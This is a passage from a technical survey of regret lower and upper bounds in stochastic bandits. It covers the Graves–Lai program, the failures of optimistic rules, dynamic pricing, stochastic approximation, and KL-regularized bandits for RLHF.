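For Gaussians, the ratio in the exponent is the squared distance from $\tilde\nu$'s mean to the best mean, divided by the squared distance to the second-best mean. This ratio approaches 1 as $\tilde\nu$'s mean decreases. Very bad early luck is improbable, but the learner then abandons the arm after so few pulls that the two effects cancel.

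Panda and Agrawal extend the analysis beyond one-parameter families. They generalize the KL-inf-UCB algorithm, which ranks each arm by the highest mean still compatible with its data, and prove that it attains the optimal constant for a broad range of reward classes. They also bound the probability of large regret. When rewards can take only finitely many values, their upper bound matches Fan and Glynn's lower bound exactly. For classes with bounded rewards or bounded moments, the exponent doesn't always approach 1, so very large regret can be rarer than in the Gaussian case.

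## Which uncertainty about rewards must be resolved to act well?

In the Lai–Robbins bound, every suboptimal arm adds its own logarithmic term because one arm's rewards give no information about another's. In practice, rewards are often related. A shop that knows how an item sells at $9 and at $11 has a good idea of how it would sell at $10. Pulling one arm then gives evidence about others, so the learner can get the evidence it needs in several ways, with different amounts of regret. Which way incurs the least regret depends on what the learner has to rule out.

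### Confusing alternatives

A world here is a full list of the arms' reward distributions, and the learner knows which worlds are possible but not which one is true. Much of this uncertainty requires no extra exploration. The learner does not need to distinguish worlds that have the same best arm, because the same action is optimal in each. And if the true best arm has a different reward distribution in some other world, the learner will notice the difference anyway, because a good learner pulls that arm in almost every round.

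The remaining worlds are the confusing alternatives. In Combes, Magureanu and Proutiere (2017), in *Minimal Exploration in Structured Stochastic Bandits*, the confusing set of a world $\nu$ with a unique best arm $a^\star$ is

$$\Lambda(\nu)=\{\nu' \text{ possible}:\ \nu'_{a^\star}=\nu_{a^\star},\ \text{and } a^\star \text{ is not the best arm in } \nu'\}.$$

A learner that only pulls $a^\star$ can't tell $\nu$ from any world in this set, and in each of them it would lose reward every round.

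### The Graves–Lai program

The fundamental inequality gives the price of ruling these worlds out, by the same argument as for the Lai–Robbins bound, with $Z$ now the share of rounds on $a^\star$. The term for $a^\star$ vanishes because the two worlds agree there, but every other arm may contribute evidence:

$$\sum_{a\neq a^\star}\mathbb{E}_\nu[N_a(T)]\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu_a\,\|\,\nu'_a)\;\gtrsim\;\log T\qquad\text{for every }\nu'\in\Lambda(\nu).$$

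Write $c_a\log T$ for the number of pulls of arm $a$. The cheapest exploration that meets all these constraints solves

$$C(\nu)=\min_{c\ge 0}\ \sum_{a}c_a\Delta_a\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{a}c_a\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu_a\,\|\,\nu'_a)\ge 1\ \text{ for every }\nu'\in\Lambda(\nu),$$

and every uniformly good algorithm has regret of at least about $C(\nu)\log T$. This is the Graves–Lai program, after Todd Graves and Tze Leung Lai, who proved a more general version in 1997 for controlled Markov chains. It is a linear program, usually with infinitely many constraints.

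When the arms are unrelated, the alternatives that are hardest to rule out change one arm at a time. The constraint for arm $a$ is then $c_a\mathcal{K}_{\inf}(\nu_a,\mu^\star)\ge1$, and the program gives the Lai–Robbins bound. Structure removes constraints or lets one arm's pulls count towards several of them. Suppose five prices have mean profits of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, with unit-variance Gaussian noise, and the shop knows that profit rises up to some price and falls after it. Combes and colleagues report that in such unimodal problems only the best arm's neighbours need a logarithmic number of pulls. Any alternative with a better price further out must also raise the neighbour on that side above 0.8, so evidence that the neighbour is worse than the best price rules out all such alternatives. The regret constant falls from 24 for unrelated arms to 16.7, and the shop does not need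 to learn exactly how bad the lowest and highest prices are.

### A bad arm that is worth pulling

The next example has three arms with unit-variance Gaussian rewards and two possible worlds, A and B, of which A is the true one. Each pull of an arm provides evidence equal to half the squared difference between that arm's means in the two worlds.

| Arm | Mean in A | Mean in B | Gap in A | Evidence per pull | Regret per unit of evidence |
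|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | no evidence |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

World B is a confusing alternative to A, since arm 1 has mean reward 0.5 in both but arm 2 is best in B. The program has one constraint, $0.02\,c_2+0.5\,c_3\ge1$. Distinguishing the worlds with arm 2 alone takes $50\log T$ pulls and incurs regret $5\log T$, while arm 3 alone takes $2\log T$ pulls and incurs regret $\log T$. Over a million rounds, that is 691 pulls and a regret of 69 with arm 2, against 28 pulls and a regret of 14 with arm 3. An efficient learner therefore pulls arm 3, even though it is the worst arm in both worlds, because it provides the same evidence with one fifth of the regret.

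In this example, logarithmic regret is unavoidable only in world A. In world B, the best arm is arm 2, which has a mean reward of 0.4 in A, so playing it distinguishes B from A and the confusing set is empty.

Rajeev Agrawal, Demosthenis Teneketzis and Venkatachalam Anantharam had already studied problems of this kind in 1989, using a model in which the learner's observation depends on its action and an unknown parameter. In *The End of Optimism?*, Lattimore and Szepesvári (2016) point out that those results rely heavily on the parameter coming from a finite set. The two-world example meets that condition, but problems where the means can vary continuously do not.

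### Why optimistic rules miss it

In this example, arm 3 is best in neither world, so most standard bandit algorithms never pull it. An optimistic rule finds the plausible world with the highest best mean and plays that world's best arm, which is arm 2 until the data rule out B and arm 1 afterwards. If the rule drops B only after about $\log T$ units of evidence, its regret is about $5\log T$, five times the minimum. Thompson sampling also plays only arms that are best in some possible world.

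One might suspect that this is an artefact of having two hand-picked worlds. Lattimore and Szepesvári found the same failure in linear bandits, where each arm is a known vector and its mean reward is the inner product with an unknown vector $\theta$. Their example has three arms in the plane,

$$e_1=(1,0),\qquad e_2=(0,1),\qquad x=(1-g,\;kg),$$

with $\theta=(1,0)$ and a small $g>0$. The mean rewards are 1, 0 and $1-g$. The best arm $e_1$ reveals the first coordinate of $\theta$, so the confusing alternatives have the form $(1,s)$. Arm $x$ overtakes $e_1$ once $s$ exceeds $1/k$. The learner can test for this in two ways:

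- A pull of $x$ costs only $g$, but the mean of $x$ differs by just $g$ between the two worlds. That gives $g^2/2$ of evidence, at a price of $2/g$ per unit.
- A pull of $e_2$ costs 1 and gives $1/(2k^2)$ of evidence, at a price of $2k^2$ per unit.

With $k=2$ and $g=0.01$, the constant is 8 if the learner tests with $e_2$ and 200 if it tests with $x$, so removing $e_2$, the worst arm, would make the constant 25 times larger.

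An optimistic rule pulls $e_2$ here because $e_2$ has not yet been ruled out as the best arm, but it stops pulling $e_2$ too early. Suppose its confidence interval after $m$ pulls of $e_2$ has a half-width of at most $\sqrt{w\log T/m}$, for some constant $w$. After $4w\log T$ pulls the half-width is at most 1/2. The true mean is 0, so if the interval is valid its upper end is at most 1, and the rule ranks $e_1$ above $e_2$ from then on. These pulls show that $e_2$ isn't the best arm, which requires $s$ to be below 1. But determining whether $x$ is best requires the much finer test of whether $s$ is below $1/k$, and the rule has to do that by pulling $x$.

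Lattimore and Szepesvári set $k=8w$. The pulls of $e_2$ then supply at most a fraction $1/(32w)$ of the required evidence, and the rest incurs regret of $2/g$ per unit. For $w=2$ and $g=0.0001$, the optimal regret constant is 512, while the optimistic rule has a constant of at least 19,600. The ratio of the optimistic constant to the optimal one grows without bound as $g$ shrinks. Thompson sampling with a nearly flat Gaussian prior fails in the same way, because after order $\log T$ pulls of $e_2$ it almost never draws a $\theta$ that makes $e_2$ look best.

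This result concerns long-run constants on particular problems. In the worst case, both methods are close to optimal, which is perhaps why the flaw was easy to miss. The flaw also appears in simulations. On the instance with $k=2$, *Indexed Minimum Empirical Divergence-Based Algorithms for Linear Bandits* (2024) reports much lower regret for its own algorithms than for LinUCB and LinTS, the linear versions of optimism and Thompson sampling. One of the new algorithms did about as well as information-directed sampling, a method that weighs expected regret against information gained.

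Optimistic rules can also do poorly when feedback is richer. *Experimental Design for Regret Minimization in Linear Bandits* (Wagenmaker, Katz-Samuels and Jamieson, 2020) studies learners that choose a combination of items and observe a noisy reward for each item, as when a driver learns the travel time of each road on a route. The paper constructs problems on which optimistic rules do worse than its algorithm by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of items. At each stage, the algorithm plans the set of pulls with the lowest estimated regret that would make its gap estimates sufficiently precise, including pulls of arms it already estimates to be bad.

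### Following the program without knowing the world

The program's solution depends on the true world, which the learner doesn't know. Combes and colleagues deal with this in an algorithm called OSSB (Optimal Sampling for Structured Bandits). In each round $t$, it solves the program as if the current average rewards were the true means, which gives a target of about $c_a\log t$ pulls for each arm. It then does one of three things:

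1. If every arm has reached its target, with a small safety margin, OSSB plays the arm with the highest average.
2. If some arm has fewer pulls than a small fixed fraction of all the rounds spent outside step 1, OSSB pulls the least-pulled arm, to keep the estimates reliable.
3. Otherwise it pulls the arm that is furthest below its target.

Combes and colleagues prove that the regret constant approaches $C(\nu)$ as the safety margin and the fraction in step 2 go to zero. The proof requires a unique best arm and a unique solution to the program, so that small errors in the estimated means cause only small errors in the targets. In a simulated linear bandit with 81 arms in three dimensions, OSSB had lower average regret than Thompson sampling, an optimistic rule, and the algorithm from *The End of Optimism?*, which solves the program only once. They ran OSSB with both the margin and the fraction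 set to zero, which the theorem doesn't cover.

### When the best arm supplies the evidence

We can change one number in the example with worlds A and B so that arm 1 gives a reward of 0.5 in A but 0.3 in B. Arm 1 is still best in A and arm 2 in B, but each world's best arm now gives a different reward in the other world. Both confusing sets are therefore empty, so $C(\nu)$ is zero and the lower bound no longer requires any logarithmic exploration.

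A greedy learner, which plays the best arm of whichever world has the higher likelihood, is enough here. Each arm's mean reward differs by 0.2 between the worlds, so each round adds 0.02 on average to the log-likelihood ratio in favour of the true world, whichever arm the learner plays. After $t$ rounds, this ratio is Gaussian with mean $0.02t$ and variance $0.04t$. The learner picks the wrong arm when the ratio is negative, which has probability $\Phi(-0.1\sqrt t)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard Gaussian distribution function. Summing this probability over all rounds gives about 50 expected wrong pulls, so the total expected regret never exceeds about 5 in world A and 15 in world B.

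The evidence can also come from outside the learner's own choices. In *Bandits with Side Observations*, Degenne, Garcelon and Perchet (2018) study a learner that occasionally observes another arm's reward without pulling that arm. If these observations arrive at any constant rate $\rho$, regret stays bounded, and each suboptimal arm contributes on the order of $\log(1/\rho)/\Delta$, up to smaller terms.

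The usual lower bound doesn't capture this. It only requires order $\log T$ observations of each arm, and free looks eventually supply all of them because their number grows in proportion to $T$. But they arrive too slowly at the start, when the learner most needs them. Degenne and colleagues recover a useful bound from the fact that cumulative regret can't decrease. Their bound grows logarithmically until $T$ reaches order $1/(\rho\Delta^2)$ and then levels off.

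### Known means and known gaps

Few learners know that the world is one of two, but some know a summary of it. Bubeck and colleagues studied what happens with two arms when the learner knows the best mean $\mu^\star$, the gap $\Delta$, or both. For a learner that knows both, take $\mu^\star=0$. Their rule starts with one pull of each arm. After that it plays the arm with the higher average if that average is above $-\Delta/2$, and otherwise pulls each arm once more. Its regret never exceeds

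$$\Delta+\frac{16}{\Delta}.$$

The proof counts pulls of the bad arm. After $s$ pulls, the bad arm's average is above the threshold with probability at most $e^{-s\Delta^2/8}$, and these probabilities sum to at most $8/\Delta^2$. The other pulls of the bad arm, apart from the first, happen only when both averages are below the threshold. The good arm's average falls below the threshold with the same probability bound, so these pulls add at most another $8/\Delta^2$. For a gap of 0.1, the total regret is at most 160.1 for any number of rounds. No rule can improve the dependence on $\Delta$ by more than a constant factor, because once $T$ is well above $1/\Delta^2$, every rule has regret of about $1/(4\Delta)$ or more in at least one of the two possible arrangements of the arms.

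Bounded regret is possible here because the two arrangements differ on both arms. Arm 1 has mean reward 0 if it is best and $-\Delta$ if it isn't, so playing it shows which arrangement holds. Knowing the gap $\Delta$ alone isn't enough for bounded regret. The learner also knew $\Delta$ in the two-point proof of logarithmic regret, but pulls of arm 1 gave no evidence about which arm was best.

What about a learner that knows only the best mean? If it is playing the best arm, then any world with a different best arm and the same $\mu^\star$ must give the current arm a lower mean. The confusing set is empty, which suggests that regret can stay bounded. Lai and Robbins had designed a rule with bounded regret for this case in 1984, and Garivier and colleagues cite further ones that appeared after the work of Bubeck and colleagues. Yet Bubeck and colleagues state that for every rule and every $T$,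 some problem with $\mu^\star=0$ and a gap between 0 and 1 has

$$R(T)\;\ge\;\frac{\log(T/139)}{2\Delta}.$$

In other words, the rescaled regret $\Delta R(T)$ would have to grow logarithmically.

The two claims don't contradict each other. Bounded regret means that regret eventually stops growing on each fixed problem, whereas in the lower bound the gap $\Delta$ is chosen after $T$ and can shrink as $T$ grows. When the gap is small, each pull of the best arm adds no regret but gives only $\Delta^2/2$ units of evidence, so the learner needs $2/\Delta^2$ rounds to gain one unit. A world outside the confusing set can therefore still be almost impossible to exclude within $T$ rounds.

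I would not lean on the logarithm itself, however.

The published proof sums $\Delta$ times the probability of a wrong pull, which gives $R(T)$ rather than $\Delta R(T)$, so it falls short of the rescaled claim by a factor of $\Delta$. For very large $T$, the claim fails on the problems the proof uses. Either arm 1 has mean reward 0 and arm 2 has mean reward −1, or arm 1 has mean reward $-\Delta$ and arm 2 has mean reward 0. A learner can pull arm 2 about $8\log\log T$ times and stay with it while its average is above −1/2. Otherwise it switches to arm 1, and returns only if arm 1's average falls clearly below 0. If arm 2 is best, the learner leaves it with probability of order $1/\log T$ and needs order $\log T/\Delta^2$ pulls to detect the mistake, so $\Delta R(T)$ stays bounded. If arm 1 is best, regret is of order $\log\log T$. The logarithmic lower bound therefore holds for a learner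 that knows only the gap, but not for one that knows only the best mean.

Partial knowledge of the gap also helps. With any number of arms, a learner that knows $\mu^\star$ and some positive lower bound $b\le1$ on the smallest gap can keep its regret below the sum of $\Delta_a+(32/\Delta_a)\log(5/b)$ over the suboptimal arms. Bubeck and colleagues achieve this by choosing an arm at random when every arm's average reward looks too low, favouring the arms whose averages are closest to $\mu^\star$.

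### The cost of learning what to test

The Graves–Lai program leaves out one more kind of uncertainty. Suppose we add to the original worlds A and B a world C, in which the arms have mean rewards of 0.5, 0.4 and −1. The learner can choose the best arm without telling A and C apart, since arm 1 is best in both, but it must tell them apart to explore efficiently. In A, pulling arm 3 rules out B with the least regret. In C, arm 3 has a mean reward of −1, as it does in B, so each pull adds 1.5 to the regret and gives no evidence against B. The learner must pull arm 2 instead. The program ignores the regret from telling A and C apart because that regret grows more slowly than $\log T$.

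*Instance-Optimality in Interactive Decision Making* (Wagenmaker and Foster, 2023) uses a search problem to show that finding the informative arms can add a lot of regret. Take 100 ordinary arms, one with a mean of 0.6 and the rest with 0.5. Add 10,000 signal arms that give no reward but display the number of an ordinary arm. One signal arm displays the best arm's number about 90% of the time, and the others display random numbers. The constant multiplying $\log T$ in the regret would be 1,980 without signal arms. With them it is about 0.16, because a few pulls of the right signal arm identify the best ordinary arm. But the learner must first find that signal arm. If it tries them in random order, it goes through about 5,000 on average and loses 0.6 each time, for a regret of 3,000. The logarithmic term would not reach 3,000 until $\log T$ was about 19,000.

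Wagenmaker and Foster measure the difficulty of this search with what they call the Allocation-Estimation Coefficient. Let $\lambda$ be a proposed way of dividing exploration among the arms, and $\omega$ a way of choosing arms to gather evidence about whether $\lambda$ is any good. For a current guess $\bar\nu$ about the world, the coefficient is

$$\inf_{\lambda,\,\omega}\ \sup_{\nu'}\ \frac{1}{\sum_a\omega_a\,\mathrm{KL}(\bar\nu_a\,\|\,\nu'_a)},$$

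where $\nu'$ ranges over the worlds in which $\lambda$ is not close to an optimal solution of the program. It is the number of rounds needed to collect one unit of evidence against the hardest of these worlds. They are not the same as the confusing alternatives, since many of them have the same best arm as $\bar\nu$.

Under regularity conditions, their algorithm has regret close to $C(\nu)\log T$, plus lower-order terms that depend mainly on this coefficient. As a partial converse, they prove that no algorithm can both stay within twice $C(\nu)\log T$ in every world and reliably find a near-optimal way to explore, unless $\log T$ is at least of the order of a closely related coefficient. This doesn't rule out an algorithm that has low regret but never finds a near-optimal way to explore. For reinforcement learning with finitely many states, earlier methods reached the optimal constant only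 after a number of rounds doubly exponential in the number of states. The new algorithm's lower-order terms are polynomial in the size of the problem.

### Settling for a good-enough action

So far the learner has had to find the best arm, however small its advantage. In the original two-world example, arm 1 is never more than 0.1 below the best arm, so a learner that accepts a loss of 0.1 per round can play arm 1 forever without learning anything. The total loss is at most 10 over 100 rounds but could reach 100,000 over a million, so whether this is sensible depends on the horizon.

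Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *Deciding What to Learn*, let the learner make this trade-off itself. They take a Bayesian view, in which the learner has a prior distribution over worlds. A target action $\tilde A$ is a rule that says which action to aim for in each world. It need not be the best one. The learner picks the target that minimizes

$$I(\text{world};\tilde A)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\text{mean reward of the best arm}-\text{mean reward of }\tilde A)^2\big].$$

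The first term is the mutual information between the world and the target, or how much the learner must find out about the world to know the target. The second is the squared loss from aiming at the target instead of the best arm, multiplied by a weight $\beta$ that the designer chooses. If A and B are equally likely, aiming for the best arm requires $\log 2\approx0.69$ nats of information and loses nothing. Always aiming for arm 1 requires no information but has a penalty of $0.005\beta$. Arm 1 is therefore the better target at $\beta=100$, where its penalty is 0.5, but the best arm is better at $\beta=200$, where the penalty for arm 1 is 1.

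The reduction in required information grows with the number of arms. If a million arms have independent means, uniform between 0 and 1, identifying the best one takes $\log 10^6\approx13.8$ nats. Identifying the first arm on the list with a mean above 0.9 takes only about 3.3 nats, because about one arm in ten qualifies and the first is usually near the top of the list. The second figure would barely change with a billion arms.

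For a fixed horizon, Arumugam and Van Roy prove that expected regret is at most

$$2\sqrt{\Gamma\,T\,I(\text{world};\tilde A)}+2T\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the root-mean-square loss from aiming at the target and $\Gamma$ limits how much squared regret the learner pays per unit of information. The bound holds for every target at once, so a single easy, nearly optimal target is enough to make it small. It requires a particular choice of $\beta$ that depends on $T$ and $\Gamma$. The second term grows linearly in $T$, which is the price of stopping short of the best arm. A learner with a fixed tolerance is therefore not uniformly good in general, and the Lai–Robbins and Graves–Lai bounds don't apply to it.

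A computed target can usually match the performance of a hand-written one, like "the first arm above 0.9", with less information. *The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn* (2021) compares computed targets with rules of the form "the first arm within a given distance of the best" in bandits with 50 arms, and finds that the computed targets required substantially less information at the same level of performance. Arumugam and Van Roy recompute the target every round, as the posterior changes, and then act as Thompson sampling would if the target were the best arm. In their simulations, a very small $\beta$ made the learner choose almost at random, and a very large one reproduced ordinary Thompson sampling. With some values in between, the learner found the best arm faster than Thompson sampling did, even though it wasn't explicitly aiming for that arm.

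## When does the logarithm come from slowly shrinking estimation error?

A greedy learner had bounded regret in the example where each world's best arm gives a different reward in the other world. Only two worlds were possible, a fixed distance apart, so the chance of a wrong guess fell exponentially. Now suppose the learner must find the best dose of a drug, which could be any number in an interval, and can choose any dose. Some other values will always be too close to the truth to rule out, however much data the learner collects, so its errors shrink but never reach zero.

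Small errors are cheap when reward varies smoothly with the action, because a smooth curve is nearly flat at its peak. If $x^\star$ is the best action and $c$ the curvature there, choosing $x$ loses about $c(x-x^\star)^2/2$, so halving the error cuts the loss to a quarter. Suppose also that every action is informative, meaning that each round adds at least a fixed amount of information about $x^\star$. The average squared error after $t$ rounds is then about $v/t$ for some constant $v$, and the total loss is about

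$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{c}{2}\cdot\frac{v}{t}\;\approx\;\frac{cv}{2}\log T.$$

In the Lai–Robbins bound, the learner incurs regret equal to the full gap on each of the pulls that keep its chance of settling on the wrong arm near $1/T$. In the smooth problem, the learner never has to choose an action for the sake of information. Evidence accumulates in proportion to $t$, and regret comes from the remaining estimation error. The Lai–Robbins constant for Gaussian arms, $2/\Delta$, grows without limit as the gap shrinks, while the smooth problem's constant, $cv/2$, has no gap term.

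### Testing and aiming

Statisticians knew the testing logarithm long before 1985. In a 1959 paper, reprinted as Chernoff (1992), *Sequential Design of Experiments*, Herman Chernoff studied an experimenter who chooses each experiment based on earlier results, pays $c$ per observation and finally names one of several hypotheses. A wrong answer costs a fixed amount. When $c$ is small, the experimenter should keep observing until the error probability falls to about $c$, which takes about $\log(1/c)/I$ observations if each one supplies $I$ units of evidence against the closest rival hypothesis. Chernoff's procedure chooses experiments that would make $I$ as large as possible if the currently favoured hypothesis were true. With $c=10^{-6}$ and $I=0.02$, the experimenter needs about 691 observations, which is also how many times the writing assistant has to try response B in a million rounds.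 Chernoff proved the procedure asymptotically optimal for finitely many states of nature, and Albert (1961), *The Sequential Design of Experiments for Infinitely Many States of Nature*, extended the results to infinitely many.

Lai and Robbins (1979), in *Adaptive Design and Stochastic Approximation*, studied how to aim at a target. A doctor, say, adjusts a drug's dose from patient to patient so that the response stays close to a desired level. Let $\theta$ be the right dose, $x_n$ the dose of patient $n$, and $Y_n$ the response measured relative to the target, with

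$$Y_n=\beta(x_n-\theta)+\varepsilon_n,$$

where the noise $\varepsilon_n$ has variance $\sigma^2$. If the doctor knows the slope $\beta$, the obvious next dose is $x_{n+1}=\bar x_n-\bar Y_n/\beta$, where the bars denote averages over the first $n$ patients. Substituting the model gives $x_{n+1}=\theta-\bar\varepsilon_n/\beta$. The expected squared error is therefore $\sigma^2/(n\beta^2)$, whatever doses the earlier patients received.

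If regret is the sum of $\beta^2(x_n-\theta)^2$ over $N$ patients, its expected value is $\sigma^2\log N$ plus a bounded term. With $\sigma=1$, a million patients add about 14 to the regret after the first dose, and half of that comes from the first thousand. *Stochastic Approximation* (Lai and Yuan, 2021), a review of the field, reports that for normal errors, the expected regret of the optimal rule under a prior on $\theta$ has the same leading term. If the doctor instead keeps a fixed spread of doses throughout, regret grows in proportion to $N$.

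If the doctor doesn't know the slope, estimating it requires varied doses, but good treatment requires doses close to $\theta$. The economists Anderson and Taylor proposed estimating the slope and intercept by least squares after every patient, then giving the next patient the dose that would be best if those estimates were correct. The rule seemed to converge in simulations, but Lai and Robbins later proved that, with positive probability, its slope estimate fails to converge to the true value.

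They found a rule that avoids the problem. It moves the dose by

$$x_{n+1}=x_n-\frac{Y_n}{n\,b_n},$$

where $b_n$ is a running guess at the slope. A wrong guess changes only the size of the step, because the sign of $Y_n$ still tends to show whether the dose is too high or too low. If $b_n$ converges to $b$ and $b/\beta$ lies between 0 and 2, regret is $\sigma^2\log N$ multiplied by $1/\{(b/\beta)(2-b/\beta)\}$. A slope guess that stays 50% too high or too low therefore increases regret by only a third. With a suitably truncated least-squares estimate as $b_n$, the factor tends to 1, so not knowing the slope adds nothing to the leading term.

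### When the best price teaches nothing

The loss is also quadratic when a seller sets a price. Suppose average demand at price $p$ is $\alpha+\beta p$ with $\beta<0$. The best price is $p^\star=-\alpha/(2\beta)$, and charging $p$ instead loses $|\beta|(p-p^\star)^2$ in revenue. But Keskin and Zeevi (2014) prove in *Dynamic Pricing with an Unknown Demand Model* that when the seller knows neither $\alpha$ nor $\beta$, every pricing policy has worst-case regret of at least order $\sqrt T$.

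The demand curve $1-0.5p$ has a best price of 1, where demand is 0.5. The curve $1.25-0.75p$ also gives a demand of 0.5 at price 1, but its best price is about 0.83. A seller who always charges 1 can't tell these curves apart. In the dosing problem, the response at the right dose matches the target, which confirms that the dose is right, but observing demand at the best price doesn't confirm that the price is right.

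*Multi-Product Dynamic Pricing in High-Dimensions with Heterogeneous Price Sensitivity* (2019) calls a price "uninformative" if the purchase-probability curves for all parameter values cross there. If such a price is optimal for some parameter value, the seller has to move away from it to learn, and loses revenue by doing so.

Keskin and Zeevi's proof shows how this leads to a square root. It rests on the van Trees inequality, a Bayesian version of the Cramér–Rao bound, which limits how small an estimator's average squared error can be, given the information in the data and in the prior. For the best price, the relevant information in the data is the sum of squared distances between past prices and $p^\star$. Apart from constants, this is also the regret. Write $S_t$ for the largest expected value of that sum over the possible demand curves after $t$ periods. The inequality gives

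$$S_T\;\ge\;\sum_{t=2}^{T}\frac{c_0}{c_1+S_{t-1}}$$

for positive constants $c_0$ and $c_1$. If $S_t$ grew only like $\log t$, the right-hand side would be of order $T/\log T$, which is far too large. The two sides can balance only if $S_T$ is at least of order $\sqrt T$.

Under greedy pricing, a seller re-estimates the demand curve each period and charges the price that looks best. The seller can get stuck at a wrong price because nothing makes the prices vary, and regret then grows linearly. Keskin and Zeevi fix this by keeping the price in period $t$ at least $\kappa t^{-1/4}$ from the average of past prices, for a constant $\kappa$. The squared deviations add up to order $\sqrt T$, which provides enough information to keep total regret within order $\sqrt T\log T$.

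Logarithmic regret is possible when the seller cannot run into this conflict. Broder and Rusmevichientong (2012), in *Dynamic Pricing Under a General Parametric Choice Model*, prove that the best achievable regret is of order $\log T$ if the demand curves are "well separated". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that this means the Fisher information about the unknown parameter exceeds some positive constant at every allowed price and parameter value. Greedy pricing based on maximum likelihood then achieves the $\log T$ rate. Without this condition, worst-case regret can be of order $\sqrt T$ even with a parametric model, so having few unknown parameters does not by itself guarantee logarithmic regret.

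Keskin and Zeevi study a more realistic setting in which regret can be logarithmic. A bank that has charged one interest rate for years knows the demand at that rate almost exactly, but not how customers would respond to another, so only the slope of the demand curve is unknown. Charging the old price reveals nothing about the slope. But if the best price differs from the old one, a seller charging close to the best price learns about the slope every period while losing almost no revenue. The lower bound on regret becomes order $\log T$, and a modified greedy rule achieves it for a fixed demand curve. Plain greedy pricing can still fail by returning to the old price. In a simulation over a million periods, its regret grew linearly, while the modified rule's grew logarithmically.

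Logarithmic regret depends on how far the best price is from the old one. If the distance is $\delta$, each sale at the best price gives information about the slope proportional to $\delta^2$. A rough calculation shows that estimating $\delta$ to within its own size takes about $1/\delta^4$ periods. For $\delta$ near $T^{-1/4}$, this takes the whole horizon, and worst-case regret is again of order $\sqrt T$.

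### Why a KL penalty makes errors cheap

Under the KL-regularized objective, a learner with $K$ possible responses chooses a policy. The best policy, $\pi^\star(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)e^{\eta r(y)}$, varies smoothly with the rewards, even though the responses don't lie on a smooth scale as doses or prices do. Any other policy $\pi$ falls short of the best objective value by $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^\star)/\eta$, which grows quadratically near $\pi^\star$.

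The case of two responses shows the size of the loss. Suppose the best policy gives the first response with probability $p$, and the learner's estimate of the reward difference is off by $\delta$. The log-odds of the learner's policy are then off by $\eta\delta$, which for small errors shifts the probability by about $p(1-p)\eta\delta$. The KL divergence between two nearby coins is the squared shift divided by $2p(1-p)$, so

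$$\text{loss}\;\approx\;\frac{1}{\eta}\cdot\frac{\big(p(1-p)\,\eta\delta\big)^2}{2p(1-p)}\;=\;\frac{\eta\,p(1-p)\,\delta^2}{2}.$$

At $p=1/2$ this is $\eta\delta^2/8$. The approximation requires $\eta\delta$ to be small. To see what happens when it is large, suppose the reference policy gives both responses equal probability, the first response is better by $\Delta$, and the learner believes it is worse by $\Delta$. The error is $\delta=2\Delta$, and the exact loss is $\Delta\tanh(\eta\Delta/2)$. The table shows this loss for $\Delta=0.1$.

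| η | Exact loss | Approximation ηδ²/8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.0462 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.1000 | 0.5 |

With a strong penalty, the mistake costs about $\eta\Delta^2/2$. With a weak penalty it costs nearly the whole gap, as in an ordinary bandit.

The penalty also keeps the actions informative. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), point out that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, every policy that could be optimal gives each response between $e^{-\eta}$ and $e^{\eta}$ times its reference probability. A learner restricted to these policies therefore keeps sampling every response that the reference policy produces, whereas an ordinary bandit learner may stop pulling an arm altogether.

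A rough calculation gives the regret for $K$ responses. Once the learner's policy is close to $\pi^\star$, it has sampled response $y$ about $\pi^\star(y)t$ times, so with unit-variance noise its reward estimate has a variance of about $1/(\pi^\star(y)t)$. To second order, the loss is $\eta/2$ times the variance of the estimation errors across responses drawn from $\pi^\star$, which averages

$$\frac{\eta(K-1)}{2t}.$$

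The probabilities cancel because the learner knows little about a rare response but also seldom uses it. Summing over rounds gives $\tfrac12\eta(K-1)\log T$. For the writing assistant with three responses and $\eta=1$, this is about 14 over a million rounds.

### Two regimes of the penalty

*Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, by Ji and colleagues, establishes how worst-case regret depends on $\eta$, $K$ and $T$, up to logarithmic factors. The bounds change form at $\eta=\sqrt{T/K}$. The table gives their orders, omitting constants and, in the upper bounds, logarithms of $K$ and of the allowed failure probability.

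| Penalty | Every algorithm's worst-case regret is at least | KL-UCB's regret is at most |
|---|---|---|
| η ≤ √(T/K) | ηK log(T/(η²K)) | ηK log² T |
| η ≥ √(T/K) | √(KT), or √(KT)/log K close to the threshold | √(KT log T) |

The threshold matches the calculation for two responses. After $T$ rounds with $K$ arms, a learner can barely detect gaps of order $\sqrt{K/T}$. Mistakes about such gaps cause regret that is quadratic in the gap if $\eta\sqrt{K/T}$ is small and linear if it is large. The lower bound for strong penalties falls to zero at the threshold because its logarithm becomes $\log 1$. From that point, the bound for weak penalties applies, which Ji and colleagues prove for at least nine arms.

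The proof for weak penalties adapts the earlier argument with $K$ fair coins and shows that failing to detect the change to one arm still causes per-round regret of the same order as the gap. With a strong penalty, this argument gives a bound of only order $\eta$, without a factor of $K$ or a logarithm.

### Why separate tests do not add up

Suppose one arm has a mean of either $1/2+\Delta$ or $1/2-\Delta$, and a second arm has a known mean of $1/2$. Until the learner has collected about one unit of evidence, it can't reliably tell which case holds, and it loses order $\eta\Delta^2$ per round. At round $t$, the hardest gap is of order $1/\sqrt t$, so the loss is of order $\eta/t$. These losses can't simply be added over all rounds to prove that regret is at least of order $\eta\log T$, because the hardest gap changes with $t$, while regret is measured on an instance with a fixed gap.

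But each round's bound uses a different problem, while a learner faces the same one throughout. The hard problem has $\Delta=0.1$ for round 100 and $\Delta=0.01$ for round 10,000. If $\Delta=0.1$, the learner has identified the sign long before round 10,000. If $\Delta=0.01$, the loss at round 100 from choosing without the sign is only a hundredth as large as when $\Delta=0.1$. For any fixed $\Delta$, a per-round loss of order $\eta\Delta^2$ lasts for about $1/\Delta^2$ rounds, so the total is of order $\eta$ however large $T$ is.

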